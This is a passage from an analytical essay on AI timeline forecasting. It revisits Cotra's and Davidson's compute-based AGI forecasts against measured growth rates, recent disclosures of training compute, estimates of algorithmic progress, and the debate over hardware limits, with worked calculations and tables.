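In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published a model that added a feedback loop. AI that can do part of the work of designing chips and algorithms speeds up progress in both, which leads to more capable AI that can do more of the work. Davidson tracked this progress with effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. His central estimate was that AI able to do all economically useful tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

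By then even 2043 seemed late to many forecasters. To find out why, Alexander used John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. The table shows annual growth. The expected growth in physical compute comes from dividing the other two expected figures.

| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
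| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. They didn't allow for developers running their chips for longer on each model, which accounts for some of the difference between forecast and actual physical compute. But about three-quarters of the overall error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from their forecasts of algorithmic progress.

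Cotra had relied on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that matching the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers can improve results on one well-defined test more easily than general ability. According to Alexander, later research found that the speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks, and that it is faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet, so Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction. Her estimate of progress would have been too low even without the adjustment, since halving every 16 months means an improvement of only 1.7 times a year.

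An error in a growth rate compounds quickly. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, it takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from the largest training runs of 2020 to the middle of Cotra's range. At 10.7 times a year, it takes less than 12 years. The forecasts also depend on the limit they set on improvements to algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor allows a 1,000-fold gain for the whole century, but algorithms that became three times as efficient every year would reach that limit in just over six years. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030.

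Alexander concluded that most of the method had worked, but that one badly estimated input had made the answer wrong. He agreed with Nostalgebraist that the result depended on a few weak numbers, but thought the one that mattered was algorithmic progress rather than cheaper chips. He credited Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner, but saw no sign of the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. Some of Alexander's critics disagree, because reasoning models get better answers by using more compute at inference, which Cotra's model didn't measure.

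Alexander also thought that the choice of anchor had turned out not to matter much, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date as all six. This is partly right, because effective compute rises tenfold in about a year at the measured growth rate, so a requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP rather than 10³¹ would delay AI by only about seven years. But this assumes that growth continues at the same rate, and nobody can increase spending several-fold every year for long.

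He also judged Cotra's horizons by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which is a different quantity. Her horizon is the time a model must wait for useful feedback during training. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word can still work on a task for hours, if skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones. Cotra had listed that possibility as a reason the long horizon might be unnecessary.

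Other critics replied that Alexander had corrected the easier half of the forecast, since researchers can measure spending, chip prices and progress in algorithms. They think Cotra got the harder half, how much compute general intelligence needs, badly wrong. A rough estimate can work well when each step is off by a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel out. It fails if one step rests on a quantity, such as the number of nematodes, that has nothing to do with the answer. Averaging it with more sensible estimates doesn't fix that. An absurdly high anchor may balance an absurdly low one, but that is no evidence for the anchors in between.

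The critics are right that a more accurate forecast date wouldn't confirm the estimated compute requirement. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from there, it would reach about 6 × 10³³ FLOP in 2030, close to Cotra's genome and medium-horizon anchors. At 3.6-fold a year, it would reach only about 10²⁹ FLOP. AGI in 2030 would therefore be consistent with either requirement, depending on the growth rate. Epoch's data support the faster rate, but they measure only how fast effective compute is growing, not how much general intelligence needs.

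## What do present AI systems show about the compute that general intelligence needs?

Existing models offer more direct evidence than biological anchors do, because if a model can do a task, its training compute was enough for that task. Until recently, outsiders couldn't apply this test to the strongest models because the developers kept their training compute secret.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The training compute he gave includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

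At Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for 32 years of brain activity, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals about 100 lifetimes. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain gives between one and 10,000 lifetimes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can do by how long the same work takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's original method, from 2025, fits a curve of the form

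$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 27 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at 90% of three-hour tasks but only half of 27-hour ones.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

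It isn't certain that a model trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP can do all this. Vladimir Nesov, who writes estimates of training compute, points out in a reply to backslashN that Kaplan's "most" doesn't rule out a higher figure for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov considers the possibility that Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be 300 lifetimes of computation. Even so, a few hundred lifetimes now seem to be enough for software tasks that take a person several working days.

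That is an upper limit for those tasks, since a better method might need less. It is not yet an upper limit for general intelligence, because METR's tasks are mostly software, while much intellectual work takes months, has no answer that a computer can check, or depends on dealing with other people. A model that fails at such work might need more training compute, different training, or just better access to the people and documents involved, and its failure alone doesn't show which.

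### Putting every model on one scale

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. To measure this progress, researchers have to compare models released years apart, but few benchmarks stay useful for that long, because tests that were hard in 2022 are too easy for 2026 models and 2022 models score nearly zero on tests from 2026.

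Ho and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by rating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two ratings. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each, much as chess ratings allow comparisons between players who have never met.

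Epoch AI describes the next step, which is to combine these capabilities with data on training compute and separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. Capability at the frontier rises by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Suppose that ten times as much compute, with the same algorithms, would add 0.45 units, and that compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch measured for Alexander's comparison. Then:

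1. More compute adds 0.45 × log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 0.25 units a year.
2. Better algorithms must account for the other 0.35 units.
3. Getting those 0.35 units from compute instead would take 10^(0.35/0.45), or about six times as much.

Algorithms have therefore become about six times as efficient in a year. Ho and colleagues reached the same estimate from the real data. The result is sensitive to how much compute is assumed to add. If a tenfold increase in compute added 0.6 units instead of 0.45, the same calculation would give a gain of only 2.8 times a year. It is hard to tell from the data which value is right, because developers usually introduce better algorithms and larger runs together.

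### Why the estimates disagree

Earlier studies often measured performance by the loss on new text, which can fail to reflect gains in capability because reinforcement learning hardly affects it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

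A model's loss can also improve faster than its capabilities. METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in capabilities. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

A third difficulty is that some improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.5 each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that gain by removing improvements one at a time from small networks. These experiments, together with gains reported in other papers, explained a factor of less than 100. The researchers could account for most of the rest only by training networks at several scales. The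 advantage of transformers over LSTMs was modest in small experiments but grew with compute.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how this affects a company's own estimate. Suppose the company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, the gain from the new algorithms is about 3.3 times. Now suppose the company instead uses the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times.

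Both answers are correct, but for different questions. The first suits a forecast in which developers keep building bigger clusters. Davidson wants the second because he is asking whether AI systems could keep improving their own software on a fixed supply of chips. He thinks the two answers differ little if companies measure progress every few months, since compute doesn't grow much in that time. Over a decade the gap can be very large, as it is for the transformer.

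### Three years at sixfold

At any of these rates, an estimate of the compute needed for general intelligence goes out of date quickly. Suppose that somebody correctly estimates the requirement at 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms:

| Years from now | Gain of 3 times a year (FLOP) | Gain of 6 times a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
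| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 216 in three years. A training run that would have needed 100 times the compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models would then need about half as much as they did. The task is the same, so a requirement in FLOP makes little sense without the year of the algorithms it assumes.

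The same conversion works backwards. With 2020 algorithms, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would have needed about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, and 5 × 10³⁰ if it improved sixfold. Those figures lie between Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors. However, a 2020 algorithm might not have reached the same abilities with any amount of compute, which would make the conversion meaningless.

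The trend in the table can't continue indefinitely either, because learning must take some computation, though nobody knows the minimum. On the central estimate, a person uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn after birth. This suggests that the minimum is at most a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs described here, unless most of the necessary computation happened during evolution.

### Not all FLOP are equal

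A FLOP can be an operation on two 16-bit numbers or two 4-bit ones, and the second takes far less energy and chip area. Before Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers. Afterwards, he guessed that it had used fewer operations, but on 16-bit numbers. Older Nvidia chips do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but by his figures the new Rubin chips do them 4.4 times as fast. A 16-bit training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore take more than four times as long as an 8-bit one on the same Rubin chips, even if engineers kept the chips equally busy.

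Outsiders often estimate training compute from the chips used, so their estimates depend on the utilisation they assume, even though utilisation doesn't change the number of operations a model needs. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 H100s for 100 days. Running at their 16-bit peak throughout, the chips would do 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An analyst who assumes 40% utilisation would put the run above 10²⁶ FLOP, at 1.7 × 10²⁶, and one who assumes 20% would put it below, at 8.5 × 10²⁵.

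Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes two ways that extra inference compute can improve performance. Some models benefit only up to the largest amount they used per task during training, while others keep improving well beyond it, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". He thinks compute extrapolation is fairly new and will improve as developers get better at managing long texts and teams of agents. Two copies of the same model can therefore have very different abilities because their users have different inference budgets.

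The compute a model uses on a task can also be compared with a brain's. In 27 hours, a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁰ FLOP. Nesov guesses that an Opus 4 model uses around 450 billion parameters per token, which takes 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If it processes 10 million tokens on a 27-hour task, it uses 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a tenth of the brain's total. It would have to process over 100 million tokens to match that total. The comparison depends on a guess about the model and an even rougher estimate for the brain, but it doesn't suggest that running such systems takes vastly more computation than thinking does.

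Finally, somebody has to discover the algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}.$$

With the same amount of labour, including the work of AI systems, ten times as much compute for experiments makes progress 2.8 times faster. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have bought more research compute to make use of AI's help, which brings AI's own share below half.

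If that is right, algorithmic progress partly moves compute from the final training run to the experiments before it. This would explain how Kaplan can report modest training totals and still call compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Large models may also help to train smaller ones by writing examples or grading answers, and the smaller model's total may not include the compute used to train the larger one. A rival who already knows the methods could repeat a 10²⁶ FLOP run with 10²⁶ FLOP, but discovering those methods may have taken several times as much. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which should make such comparisons easier.

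### Have chips stopped improving?

Hardware determines how many of these operations anyone can afford. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, Dettmers argued that physical limits will stop AI well short of general intelligence. Tim Dettmers is an expert on running neural networks with short number formats, and made the 2015 brain estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s. The argument goes roughly as follows:

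1. Moving data limits useful computation, and smaller transistors help with that much less than they help with arithmetic.
2. The performance that GPUs offer for their price peaked around 2018. Since then the gains have come from features that engineers can add only once, such as matrix circuits, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.
3. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply them, so costs stayed manageable, but now developers have to pay for the growth.
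4. Scaling therefore has one or two years left before it becomes physically infeasible. Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.

Nvidia's specifications partly support the second step. The V100, from 2017, had a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s at 300 watts. The B300, from 2025, reaches 2,250 trillion at up to 1,400 watts, so 16-bit operations per joule rose only about fourfold in eight years. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers on the B300 raises its peak nearly sevenfold, but developers can't repeat that gain by going from 4 bits to one.

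Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that better software could get much more out of existing chips, since leading training runs often reach only about 20% utilisation and inference is often below 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers would add to that gain. Fu also called models a lagging indicator, because those of 2025 came from older hardware and the results of clusters of over 100,000 of the latest GPUs were not yet visible.

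Fu expects roughly another tenfold gain, which is about what the known figures allow. ByteDance has reached 55% utilisation, 2.75 times the 20% that Fu considers typical, and the peak speed of OpenAI's Jalapeño is about four times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 11, though the gain in practice would probably be lower because faster arithmetic makes it harder for memory to keep up. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the cost of moving data, and Fu stressed the performance that current software wastes. Their positions are compatible, since both treat further hardware gains as limited. They disagree mainly about how much is left and whether AI needs more.

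Epoch estimated in 2023 that CMOS processors could in principle become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of the time. That limit is about 100 times the efficiency of a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, if one of the brain's operations counts as one 4-bit FLOP. So the physics of ordinary chips doesn't seem to rule out a machine that thinks with as little energy as a person. But the estimate covers only processors, and Dettmers is more worried about memory. It also gives no reason to think that manufacturers will get near the limit soon.

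Dettmers also argues from biology that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and couldn't supply enough energy if human brains were any larger. Even if that is true of bodies, the limit doesn't apply to data centres, where a single site drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

The essay's main weakness is that its third step leaves out better algorithms, which can provide exponentially growing resources as well as better chips can. A sixfold algorithmic gain every year is much faster than GPUs ever improved. Dettmers considers the transformer close to physically optimal and expects only small gains from new ideas. But the Claude Sonnet results show large gains from better training alone, with almost no change in pre-training loss, so a nearly optimal network design wouldn't imply that progress is nearly over.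 Since Dettmers suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, METR has measured time horizons doubling every few months.

The claim in the title depends partly on how Dettmers defines AGI. Dettmers requires AGI to do physical work, and argues that data for training robots will remain too expensive. That argument has little bearing on whether AI can do most intellectual work. Dettmers also considers current AI useful. In a later post, Dettmers advised readers to have agents write over 90% of their code and text, and said that an AI model had written more than 95% of the AGI essay from dictation.

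### One training run, costed twice

To see what specialised hardware changes, consider a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a data centre that draws 100 megawatts. Suppose each B300 GPU runs at 30% of its 16-bit peak, uses 2 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, and rents for $4 an hour. Suppose also that each operation on general-purpose processors takes 30 times as much energy and money, consistent with the rough estimate earlier that specialised hardware is some tens of times more efficient. The last column shows the same GPUs after one year of sixfold algorithmic progress.

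| | General-purpose processors | GPUs | GPUs with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Energy (gigawatt-hours) | 2,500 | 82 | 14 |
| Time | 2.8 years | 34 days | 6 days |
| Rent | $4.9 billion | $165 million | $27 million |

Specialised hardware cuts the energy, time and rent by a factor of 30, but the network still needs 10²⁶ operations. Dividing the operation count by 30 as well would count the same gain twice. People make this mistake when they argue that general intelligence must need far less than 10²⁶ FLOP because specialised machines are more efficient than general ones. Only a different method of learning lowers the count, as in the last column.

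Hardware can still lower the number of operations needed indirectly, by making methods such as sparse networks practical. Fast hardware can also raise it, because developers will accept a wasteful method if it runs fast enough on their chips. GPUs have probably had both effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

The distinction matters more for larger requirements. If general intelligence needed 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, training it on the GPUs in the table would take about 820 terawatt-hours, around a fifth of annual US electricity use, and cost $1.6 trillion in rent. Chips 200 times as efficient, the full gap between 2023 processors and Epoch's limit, would cut the energy to about 4 terawatt-hours. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, three years of progress would achieve about the same reduction on existing chips.
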